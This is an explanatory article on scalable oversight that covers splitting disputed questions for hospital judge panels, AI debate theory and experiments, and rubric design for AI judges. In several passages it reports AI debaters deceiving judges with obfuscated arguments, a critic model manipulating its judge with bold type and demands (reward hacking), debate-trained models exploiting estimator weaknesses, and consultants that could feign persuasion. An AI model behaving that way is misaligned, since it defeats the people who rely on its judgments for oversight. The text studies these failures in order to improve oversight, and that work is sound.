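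The remaining stopping rule applies to disagreements about values. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026) examined how AI models distort real events when they retell them as stories. AI judges disagreed in 65.9% of comparisons where a perpetrator's responsibility was at issue and in 2.7% of the others. Three of the study's authors also disagreed on those cases. They largely agreed on whether a story had distorted events but not on whether the distortion was warranted, which more factual sub-questions would not have settled.

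### Running it on the medical summary

Suppose the hospital's three judges are A, B and C, and the hospital allows 30 judgments for this summary. The first vote uses three of those judgments. A and B approve the summary and C rejects it, so the disagreement trigger fires.

The hospital then asks for reasons. A and B point to the sentence saying that the drug lowers the risk of stroke in older patients, and to figures that match their sources. C points to the list of trials, which has eleven entries instead of twelve. The missing trial found no reduction in strokes. The judges are relying on different facts, so there is no reason yet to think they disagree because of their values.

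The hospital writes two questions from these reasons and adds two fixed checks from its rubric. It also decides in advance that an omission counts against the summary only if it could change the conclusion. Twelve judgments later, it has these answers:

| Sub-question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does every figure match its source? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the text mention serious side effects? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
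| Does the summary cover all twelve trials? | No | No | No |
| Would the conclusion hold with the missing trial included? | Yes | Yes | No |

A and B had not counted the trials, and once they do, they accept C's point. The only sub-question still in dispute is whether the missing trial would change the conclusion. This is narrower than the original question, because settling it requires only the missing trial and the existing results for older patients.

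A second round of reasons explains the split. A and B thought that the missing trial had enrolled only middle-aged patients, while C had found a table of results for patients over 65. The hospital therefore asks whether the trial reports strokes separately for older patients, and whether combining those results with those of the other trials would eliminate the benefit. After checking the table and the combined figures, all three judges answer yes to the first question and no to the second, because the benefit is smaller but still there.

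The process has now used 21 of its 30 judgments, and no disputed part remains. C may accept both answers but still reject the summary because C thinks doctors should always hear about an unfavourable trial. The dispute is then about what to tell doctors rather than what the trials found, so the hospital should stop splitting the question and record C's objection.

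## How debate follows a disagreement to one checkable point

In the hospital example, the judges answered four sub-questions and then broke down only the one they still disagreed on. AI debate works similarly, except that the disagreement is between two AI systems and the judge checks only the final point in dispute. Researchers have studied debate through proofs and experiments.

### One path through an argument

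Suppose a conclusion depends on two claims, each of those depends on two more, and so on for ten levels. The argument then rests on 2¹⁰ = 1,024 basic claims, and a judge would have to check them all to verify the whole argument. In a debate, one side defends the argument and the other says, at each level, which of the two claims is wrong. After ten choices they reach a single basic claim, and the judge checks only that one.

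Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are really 172.

1. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. She says 97 are below 512 and 76 are above it.
2. The judge checks that the two numbers add up to 173. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 75 primes, so he challenges that half.
3. Alice splits the upper half into two quarters and claims 38 primes in each. The last quarter really contains 37, so Bob challenges it.
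4. After ten choices, one number is left. Alice counts it as prime and Bob doesn't, so the judge tests it.

Alice can hide her extra prime anywhere in the range, but Bob can always find it because he can count the primes in each half. If her first answer had been correct, he would have had no winning challenge. Each added level doubles the number of end points but adds only one choice to the path, so with twenty levels it takes twenty choices to reach one of more than a million end points.

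One path is evidence about the whole argument only because Bob has a strong incentive to pick the weakest branch. A judge who picked branches at random would learn much less from finding that the end point is correct.

The same method can work for everyday questions. In another example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate covers only the passport and leaves out other considerations, such as the beaches. Irving and colleagues also warn against stopping as soon as the judge feels sure, because this judge might have felt sure about Bali before hearing about the passport, and then about Alaska before hearing about the expedited service. The debate should end when one side has nothing to add that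 could change the judge's mind.

### What the theory guarantees

Irving and colleagues prove how much a perfect debate could achieve. Their judge is a procedure H that reads a question q and the debaters' statements, and returns "true" or "false". It runs in polynomial time, so its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alice can win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

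This means she has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she has an answer (x₂), and so on until the judge returns "true".

A judge who hears no statements can settle only the questions it can answer unaided. With one statement, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check once someone supplies them. If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. One example is working out perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

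The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which could take unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies H without mistakes. Irving and colleagues treat it as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. Whether debate works in practice depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which only experiments can test.

Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. An AI judge that saw six random pixels of a digit identified it 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole picture took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. Accuracy was only 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to name a digit in advance, because it could change which digit it argued for during the game.

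Debate also needs a rule that a debater can win by refuting one of the other side's points. Otherwise the judge would have to hear about every point. The rule is fair in the prime-number example, because one wrong count makes the total wrong. But a conclusion drawn from twelve drug trials may still hold if one of them is flawed. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high.

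### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob won the prime-number debate because he could tell which half of the range contained the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what happens when the honest side can't do this. They ran debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges, and found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make true claims that together gave a false impression, so they let the opponent challenge whether the claims supported the answer. But they found no way to stop what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both sides know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

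Large numbers provide a simple example. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose both debaters have run the test on an enormous number and know that it is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater still says it is prime, and offers two claims in support:

- The number has no factor between 2 and X.
- It has no factor between X and its square root.

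One claim must be false, because the smaller of the two primes can't be larger than the square root. But to know which claim is false, the honest debater would need to know roughly where that prime is, and finding it could take far longer than either debater has. So the honest debater has to guess each time the dishonest one splits the range. The debate will almost certainly end at a range with no factor in it, so the judge will side with the wrong answer.

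Barnes and Christiano also describe a way to defend any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and argues for two claims, "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true, because F is false. So exactly one claim is wrong, but someone unsure about A can't tell which. The debater can split each claim again with a new uncertain statement. After ten levels there are 1,024 claims, and each is equally likely to be the only false one. An opponent who follows the dispute down one path has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false claim.

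A judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody can find a fault, because honest arguments can look the same. A judge who checks individual steps will find them correct in an honest argument and almost always correct in an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest physics arguments, and each already had 20 to 30 steps with much of the tree not yet expanded. At the end points, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable. They consider the factoring example easier because the honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the primality test is much easier than finding factors, whereas the physics arguments had no similar difference to point to.

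How far a judge can trust an argument depends on how many flaws it would take to overturn the conclusion. If one flaw among 1,024 claims is enough, 100 random checks will find it less than 10% of the time. If the conclusion fails only when at least 100 claims are wrong, 30 random checks will find a wrong one about 95% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we may be able to trust only arguments that are small or robust enough for this kind of search, and they believe many important decisions lack such an argument.

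### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a later form of debate in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. As the estimator, he gives probabilities, and Alice, the prover, has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong.

1. Alice answers the original question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a little if his estimate favours her answer.
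2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into a few claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false claims.
4. The protocol picks one combination at random according to Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the question. If the result differs from his earlier estimate in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points and he loses them. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points and he gains them.
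5. Alice chooses a claim to examine further, and the process repeats. At the last level, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities. Later rounds are worth more points, so the human check can outweigh what came before.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten claims, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that exactly one claim is false, so he can give each a 90% chance of being true and still hold that the whole argument fails. Alice earns many points only if she happens to open the false claim. If she opens one of the others, Bob's estimate was off by only 10 percentage points, and if she uses the same trick on the next level, he will probably be off by only 1 percentage point. Hiding the flaw therefore no longer gains her much.

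Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator needs only somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover to avoid losing to it, provided each question splits into only a few claims. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if it can answer every claim correctly and the argument is *stable*.

Stability measures how easily errors in the parts can change the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being changed, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning a quarter of these favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, leaves only half in favour, so the majority disappears. If someone chooses that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being overturned, but the majority disappears every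 time. The conclusion is therefore four times as likely to change as any one of those studies, and ρ is 4.

That figure is the same for 30 studies or 300. But if a conclusion required all 300 studies to be sound, overturning any one of them would overturn the conclusion, and ρ would be 300. A flaw is easiest to hide in this kind of argument. The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, including true ones, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

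The guarantee also gets weaker as arguments get deeper. An honest prover is guaranteed an average gain of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth. In the ten-level argument described earlier, both claims have to be true at every split, so ρ is 2 and the guaranteed gain is 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048. The estimator's errors have to be smaller than that. The theorem's bound on the estimator's work grows with the square of the precision required, a factor of more than 4 million here, so it would be easier to check all 1,024 end points. The protocol saves work when ρ is much smaller than the number of claims at each split, as when many pieces of evidence support a conclusion and no single one is essential.

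These results are recent, and a revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

The first attempt to train models on the full protocol failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had two copies of a 1-billion-parameter language model debate questions about long passages. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what training can teach, and argue that the models' small size isn't the whole explanation. That claim is hard to test with models so weak that, before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The experiment shows that the right incentives aren't enough to make models learn honest play, but it provides little evidence about how capable models would do.

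### Experiments with debate

Many early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, so their help was almost bound to be valuable. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues also tested debate without that advantage. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, debate could then do worse than letting the judge answer the question directly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gave the first evidence that training models to win debates makes judges more accurate.

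Newer experiments often use a simpler format, in which one model proposes a solution and another criticises it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested this on code, logic and mathematics. The critic could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate helped in five of eight combinations of subject and models, mostly by making judges less likely to accept wrong solutions. With one pair of Qwen models, for example, macro-F1 on programming problems was 0.692 when a single model explained its own solution and 0.833 with debate.

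The rest of the debate didn't help the judge. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first statement, macro-F1 on the same problems was 0.846. The judge benefited from a capable critic's search for faults, but there was no sign that further exchanges brought the dispute to a more checkable point. However, the rebuttals didn't have to narrow the dispute at each turn, so the experiment didn't test the branching method that Irving and colleagues described.

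The judges also seem to have followed the critic more than they checked its arguments. For the same Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop may come from question difficulty, since critics tend to get harder questions wrong. Still, Elasky and colleagues think the judges often accepted the critic's conclusions without checking them.

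A critic can be more useful during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a Google DeepMind experiment that trained models on competition mathematics using an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked early and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers.

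The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. It used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject solutions for their "catastrophic" flaws. Accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without a limit on the length of the critic's criticism. The limit fixed this, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that it may also keep the critic from explaining subtle errors.

The evidence from people is less encouraging. In a preliminary experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 192 participants answered hard questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. Participants who chatted with it were right 69% of the time, and those who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73%, not significantly different from the model alone. GPT-3.5 is now an old model, though, and each debate had only one turn.

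### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Debate is supposed to lead the judge to the actual flaw. But a judge can reject a bad solution without finding the flaw, perhaps because the critic sounded confident or an unrelated step looked odd. Most studies record only the verdict, so their results don't show whether the judge found the flaw.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built *FindTheFlaws* to measure the difference. It contains correct and flawed solutions in several subjects, with experts' descriptions of the errors in most of the flawed ones. AI models classified each solution as correct or flawed without a debate, and another model checked whether the errors they identified matched the experts' descriptions. The table shows the best model's score on each task.

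| Material | Telling correct from flawed (F1) | Naming the flaw (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| University mathematics | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Arguments about whether programs work | 0.97 | 0.77 |

Some models were clearly much worse at saying what was wrong with a solution than their verdicts would suggest. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at spotting flawed solutions but worse at explaining the flaws. The two columns use different measures, so the gap between them isn't the exact share of rejections made for the wrong reason.

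One set of cases tests this problem directly, using arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but give faulty reasons for it. The best model identified the fault in only 40% of cases, and human experts did so in 26%. The experts' low score may also mean that some of these faults are hard to pin down, but it still suggests that judges can easily miss bad reasoning when they agree with the conclusion.

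This is a reason for the hospital to ask judges to explain their verdicts even when they agree. If two judges reject a summary for different faults and only one fault is real, their agreement is partly luck.

### Resolving a disagreement together

In debate, each side has to keep defending its answer even after hearing a better argument. Jiang and colleagues compared debate with the collaborative search for a crux described earlier, using 620 questions from three sets of expert-level multiple-choice problems. On each question, two AI consultants disagreed and exactly one was right.

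In the collaborative condition, each consultant read the other's reasoning, listed every point of conflict and said who had the stronger case on each. It then kept its answer or adopted the other one. This continued until they agreed or had taken five turns, and then a weaker model gave the final verdict. In the debate condition, the consultants defended their original answers for five rounds. In a third condition, each gave the judge five rounds of independent advice.

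| Accuracy on disputed questions | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Independent advice | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant, no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Collaboration beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of consultants, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in 8 of them. But most of the advantage came from the second pair of consultants. With the first pair, collaboration did worse than independent advice.

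The last row shows that always accepting the stronger consultant's first answer would have given the right answer more often, on average, than the judge did after either debate or collaboration. This policy requires knowing which consultant is stronger, which isn't always possible. To test whether collaboration did more than let the stronger model win, Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a sample in which each consultant was initially right about half the time. Collaboration then averaged 58.8% across the 12 combinations and debate averaged 42.4%, so collaboration did improve on the consultants' first answers.

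The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they agreed on 607 questions, and the judge accepted their answer on 605. The accuracy figures imply that in at least 215 of its 619 verdicts, more than a third, the judge accepted a wrong answer that the consultants had agreed on. On each of those questions, one consultant had started with the right answer and been talked out of it.

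The consultants' reported confidence was of little use for detecting this. Jiang and colleagues counted "high" confidence as 0.75 and scored it by its squared distance from 1 if the answer was right and from 0 if it was wrong. A consultant that always reported high confidence would score about 0.06 on right answers and 0.56 on wrong ones. GLM-4.6 scored 0.075 when it kept a right answer and 0.549 when it switched to a wrong one, so it almost always reported high confidence in both cases.

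The judge therefore had little to do, and the result depended mainly on whether the consultants could resolve the question themselves. Jiang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a weak judge no longer has to choose between two sophisticated arguments. In a further test with the first pair of consultants, collaboration beat debate by an average of 6.3 percentage points when the judges were weakest, but did slightly worse than debate when they were stronger. However, a judge that accepts nearly every consensus provides little oversight. Jiang and colleagues assumed that consultants follow instructions and reason honestly, and didn't test dishonest ones. A dishonest consultant could pretend to be persuaded, or persuade an honest partner, and this judge would probably accept their consensus.

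### What a panel of judges can borrow

The hospital's splitting procedure already uses debate's most useful idea, which is to break down only the sub-questions in dispute. With six sub-questions at every split, three judges would need 774 judgments to answer all 258 questions in a three-level tree. If they disagree on just one sub-question at each level and break down only that one, they answer 18 questions and make 54 judgments. If they disagree on two sub-questions at every split, the totals rise to 42 questions and 126 judgments.

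Ignoring the other branches is less safe for a panel than for a debate. In a debate, an honest opponent has a strong reason to challenge the weakest claim in order to win. If a capable opponent leaves a claim unchallenged, they have probably checked it and found nothing wrong. Judges on a panel have no such incentive. They may agree on a sub-question because all of them checked it or because none of them did, and an error they all share stays hidden. The theorem about perfect debate therefore doesn't apply to them. Giving one person or model the job of attacking the summary would restore some of that incentive, and the experiments by Elasky and colleagues suggest that even one round of criticism can help.

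A panel can run into the obfuscation problem even when everyone is honest. An experienced doctor may be sure that a summary's conclusion is wrong, because it doesn't fit what she has seen in patients, but be unable to say which of the summary's many steps is at fault. If the panel opens branches one at a time, it could check a dozen sound steps and wrongly conclude that her objection is baseless.

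Before opening any branches, the panel can judge stability by asking how many parts would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail. If one would be enough, finding no fault in a few parts means little, so the panel should check them all or report that it couldn't decide. If many would have to be wrong, the panel can reasonably check a random sample. Judges could also give each part a probability instead of a yes or no, so that the doctor can express a small doubt about every step without picking one. No one has yet tested either idea on a panel of overseers.

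Judges who discuss a dispute until they agree may agree on the wrong answer. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, consultants nearly always reached a consensus, but it was wrong in more than a third of cases. The hospital should keep each judge's first verdict on file and ask anyone who switches to name the evidence that changed their mind. The other judges can then check that evidence, such as a table in the missing trial. If a judge switched only because a colleague seemed sure, the hospital should still treat the item as disputed.

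Finally, debate works only if the point it ends on can settle the dispute, so it doesn't help with the differences in values described earlier.

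## Whether finer questions raise agreement and accuracy

Once the hospital has found the part of a summary that its judges dispute, narrower questions still have to produce better verdicts, meaning that the judges agree more often or are right more often. Researchers usually measure agreement because it needs no answer key, but agreement and accuracy can each improve without the other.

Suppose two judges correctly say that a summary is reliable and one wrongly says it isn't. The hospital replaces the question with "Does the summary report the main result?" The hospital means the effect on strokes, which the summary reports. All three judges think it means the effect on deaths, which the summary leaves out, so they answer no. Agreement has risen from one pair of judges in three to all three pairs, while accuracy has fallen from two judges in three to none.

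Studies of AI judges often measure the judges' agreement with people. This is a better guide to accuracy than agreement among the judges, but on fuzzy tasks the people may be wrong too.

### Judging summaries clause by clause

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) provided the best-known early evidence for asking finer questions. It compared two ways of checking whether a summary is faithful, meaning that the source supports everything in it, using 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers. In one, three annotators each rated the whole summary on a scale. In the other, three annotators marked every clause as faithful or unfaithful, and the summary's score was the share of faithful clauses.

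The table shows how far annotators' scores for the same summary typically differed, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with limits on copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order, so they seem to measure roughly the same quality. Clause-by-clause scores gave more precise estimates for the same number of summaries.

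Part of the drop in spread comes from averaging, though, which brings annotators' total scores closer together whether or not they agree on individual clauses. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses and each annotator has an 80% chance of marking each clause as faithful, independently of the others. Their scores would have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 points. That is half the spread of the whole-summary ratings of stories, even though these annotators agree on individual clauses only by chance.

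A second experiment suggests that the annotators did agree on individual clauses. Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 clauses, by swapping names or negating statements, and left another 50 unchanged. Annotators classified 93% of the clauses correctly, and their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. So people can judge single clauses well, at least when the errors are this clear. But nobody judged the same summaries as wholes, so the experiment can't show that judging clause by clause made people more accurate.

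In the same experiment, pointing annotators to the relevant part of the source made almost no difference to accuracy or agreement. Accuracy was 92% with highlighted passages, even when the researchers had chosen the passages by hand, and kappa fell slightly to 0.63. Automatic highlights cut the time per clause from 116 to 85 seconds for the first five clauses of a summary, but annotators soon knew the source well enough not to need them. Almost all of them said they had to read the whole document first, and marking a clause as wrong required a thorough search beyond the highlights. Sub-questions therefore probably won't save a hospital's judges from reading the trials.

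Judging only some of the clauses saves more time. Scores based on a random half of the clauses had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores, although the spread between annotators grew by 30–40%. This works for comparing AI systems that make many errors, but it is much riskier for approving one summary, because a judge who checks half the clauses has only a 50% chance of seeing a single dangerous mistake.

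### Correctness, relevance and risk

Faithfulness is only one quality that overseers judge. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, tested whether finer judging helps with others. They collected 100 questions from real patients and three answers to each, one from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from a Llama model. Six physicians took part, and three of them judged each of the 300 answers on three points:

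- **Correctness:** does the answer match current medical knowledge?
- **Relevance:** does it address the question the patient asked?
- **Risks:** does it tell the patient about risks and reasons not to use a treatment?

The physicians judged each answer both as a whole and one sentence at a time, alternating between the two methods in blocks. When judging by sentence, they rated up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer and could still see the rest of the text. Their agreement depended heavily on what they were judging.

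| Quality | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

The ranges come from two ways of scoring the sentence ratings. Breaking answers into sentences raised agreement on correctness but sharply lowered it on relevance. Agreement on risks was low whether raters judged whole answers or single sentences.

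The sizes of these effects are less certain than they look, because they are measured with free-marginal kappa, which tends to be high when most verdicts are the same. Correctness scores for sentences averaged about 0.97 out of 1. If that means 97% of verdicts were "correct", physicians who gave verdicts at random at that rate would still have a kappa of about 0.87. Much of the agreement on correctness could reflect how rarely the physicians found a fault. The fall in agreement on relevance may also be partly statistical, since average relevance scores dropped from 0.85 to 0.72, which made the verdicts less one-sided.

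Another small test gives some reason to doubt that finer questions make individual physicians more consistent. Each physician judged six answers again at the end of the study. On correctness, they repeated their earlier verdict 97% of the time for whole answers and 86% for sentences. On relevance, the figures were 86% and 64%, respectively. Six answers are too few to settle the matter.

The study has no answer key, so it can't measure accuracy directly, but the scores for physician-written answers provide indirect evidence. These answers averaged 0.78 for correctness when judged whole and 0.99 when judged sentence by sentence. A team of doctors had prepared them as reference answers, so the higher score is probably closer to the truth. Bologna and colleagues suspect that judges of whole answers marked them down for being shorter than the AI models' answers, and that judging one sentence at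 a time reduced this bias. However, an answer can leave out something essential even if every sentence is true, so some of the lower scores may reflect omissions that can't be found by judging sentences separately.

Judging sentence by sentence took 460 seconds per answer on average, compared with 239 for judging whole answers. Rating three sentences instead of six cut the time to about that of whole-answer judging, and the results still correlated strongly with the full ratings. The physicians found the sentence method harder, and it made them no more confident.

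### Context and omissions

The difference between correctness and relevance comes from where a judge has to look. To check the statement "The fourth trial lasted two years", a judge needs only that statement and the trial report, so separating the statement from the rest of the summary removes distractions. Bologna and colleagues expect finer judging to suit factual questions like this.

A sentence's relevance depends on its context. A sentence about how often patients took the drug may be essential in a summary for prescribers but pointless in a newsletter. It may also be redundant if another sentence covers the same thing. Two judges who see it highlighted on its own can make different assumptions about its role. One physician in the study found highlighted sentences tricky because they still had to be read in context.

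Omissions are harder still, because there is no sentence to judge. If a summary of twelve trials leaves out an unfavourable one, every sentence about the other eleven can be accurate. A panel that checks the summary sentence by sentence would agree that every sentence is accurate and approve it, even though it is misleading.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well AI judges detect errors in clinical notes. They paired each sound note with a version containing one known error, then measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower, which would be 0.5 by chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Judges still didn't detect omissions well enough to be useful when the researchers changed the criteria, wording or answer format, or had several judges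 vote.

Breaking up the source instead of the note helped. An AI model first listed the facts established in the conversation between doctor and patient, then checked whether the note contained each one. This replaces "Is anything missing?" with questions such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?" About a third of the improvement came from the list alone, and the rest came from asking for a separate verdict on each fact.

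This is an improvement in accuracy, because Fox and colleagues knew which fact they had removed. The method with separate checks flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes. A single prompt containing the same steps flagged 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2%. Both missed most omissions, and neither worked well when the removed fact also appeared elsewhere in the note.

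People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as they caught factual errors. For the blood-pressure summary, human judges may therefore need only one question, "Does the summary cover all twelve trials?" AI judges should probably get a question about each trial. With three judges, that takes 36 judgments instead of three. A list made from the source also can't reveal what the source lacks, such as a side effect that none of the trials looked for.

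Finer judging can sometimes find omissions without such a list. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), two AI judges were better at noticing missing evidence or incomplete coverage when they saw one step or passage at a time, but better at noticing shallow reasoning or drift from the topic when they saw the whole report. A plausible explanation for the first result is that some omissions are visible within a single passage. A judge can see that a claim lacks supporting evidence by reading its paragraph, but may find no sign in the text that a trial was left out.

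### Itemised rubrics for AI judges

Yes-or-no checklists can make AI judges agree much more. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a method called CheckEval raised average agreement across twelve judge models by 0.45 and kept a strong correlation with human judgement. But CheckEval both split broad criteria into narrow questions and replaced rating scales with yes-or-no answers, so the simpler answers could explain some of the gain.

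Asking narrower questions doesn't reliably make AI judges agree more with people. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, 2026) compared rubrics with a single overall score to rubrics with a separate score for each criterion. They used student essays on three topics and AI responses to written instructions. For each type of rubric, they compared an AI judge's scores with those of people who had answered the same kind of question.

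The table gives Kendall's τ for GPT-4o, where 1 means the AI judge and the people put everything in the same order and 0 means no relation. The essay figures for separate criteria are averages over four or five criteria. The last two columns give a fairer comparison because each rubric there has three examples, whereas the original overall rubrics for essays contained many scored examples.

| Task | Overall score | Separate criteria | Overall score, three examples | Separate criteria, three examples |
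|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay topic 1 | 0.437 | 0.449 | 0.387 | 0.535 |
| Essay topic 4 | 0.695 | 0.658 | 0.687 | 0.675 |
| Essay topic 6 | 0.629 | 0.575 | 0.644 | 0.620 |
| Following instructions | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.585 | 0.471 |

Separate criteria did better only on topic 1. Huynh and colleagues point out that its overall rubric was especially complex and required several difficult decisions at once. This fits the idea that decomposition works best on questions too large to hold in mind, although it is only one case out of four.

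When GPT-4o answered all the questions about a response to an instruction in one request, τ was 0.167 and the judge leaned heavily towards "yes". When each question was sent separately, τ was 0.464. A Llama model showed nearly the same pattern. The likely cause is a halo effect, where a judge's overall impression influences its answer to every question. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgments as its main method for this reason. If the hospital uses AI judges, it should send each sub-question in a new request.

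These comparisons measure how well an AI judge reproduces people's answers to narrow questions, not whether answering those questions leads people to a better overall verdict. When the same experts gave each response to an instruction both an overall score and a set of yes-or-no answers, the two resulting rankings had a rank correlation (τ) of only 0.534. One reason may be that a simple share of "yes" answers counts every question equally, even though some matter more.

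On the instruction task, AI judges matched people significantly better when all three human experts had given the same overall score. A disagreement trigger selects items on which overseers differ, so average results for AI judges probably make them look more reliable than they would be on those items.

### Listing the evidence before the verdict

In *Cherry-pick Override*, having AI judges list the evidence on both sides before giving a verdict corrected about half of their mistaken one-sided verdicts at best. That figure leaves out claims the judges had previously handled properly and now got wrong, so the net improvement was smaller.

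| Judge | One-sided verdicts on mixed evidence, before | After | Change in wrong "conflicting" verdicts | Net change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 27 | +11 | −6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 33 | +3 | −9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 58 | 0 | −14 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | 37 | −5 | 0 |

Mistral Small 4 corrected 14 of its 32 mistakes but made 19 new ones of the same kind, so it did slightly worse on mixed evidence. The clearest improvement was in gpt-oss-120b, which gave fewer one-sided verdicts without calling more one-sided evidence "conflicting".

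When the judges still gave one-sided verdicts, they had often listed evidence for the other side themselves. GPT-5.6 Terra had done so in 18 of its 27 remaining one-sided verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 23 of 33. Answering the smaller questions well didn't ensure that the answers influenced the verdict.

Clear instructions reduced one-sided verdicts more than listing the evidence did. GPT-5.6 Terra gave about 51 fewer one-sided verdicts when the prompt included a detailed definition of "conflicting", worked examples and an instruction to use that label when evidence was mixed, rather than only naming and briefly describing the possible verdicts. Listing the evidence reduced the number by only 17. This is a reason to clarify a question before breaking it down.

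Accuracy here means matching the dataset's labels, which may be unreliable. When two reviewers relabelled 20 of the claims, one called three conflicting and the other called two conflicting, and they disagreed on all five.

### Rewriting the criteria that divide judges

Unlike the experiments above, *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) used disagreement to decide what to change, which makes it the closest test of targeting. It tested five AI judges from three companies on three datasets that already had human scores: news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and everyday conversations (USR).

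1. An editor model split each rubric into short criteria. HealthBench's 34 criteria stayed as they were.
2. On a fifth of the data, each judge marked every criterion as passed, failed or not applicable.
3. Han and Kim calculated how often pairs of judges disagreed on each criterion and selected the most disputed ones, up to five and never more than half of any list.
4. The editor rewrote each selected criterion once, after seeing examples that had split the judges and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it added examples that every judge had passed or failed.
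5. The judges scored the remaining data with the new rubric.

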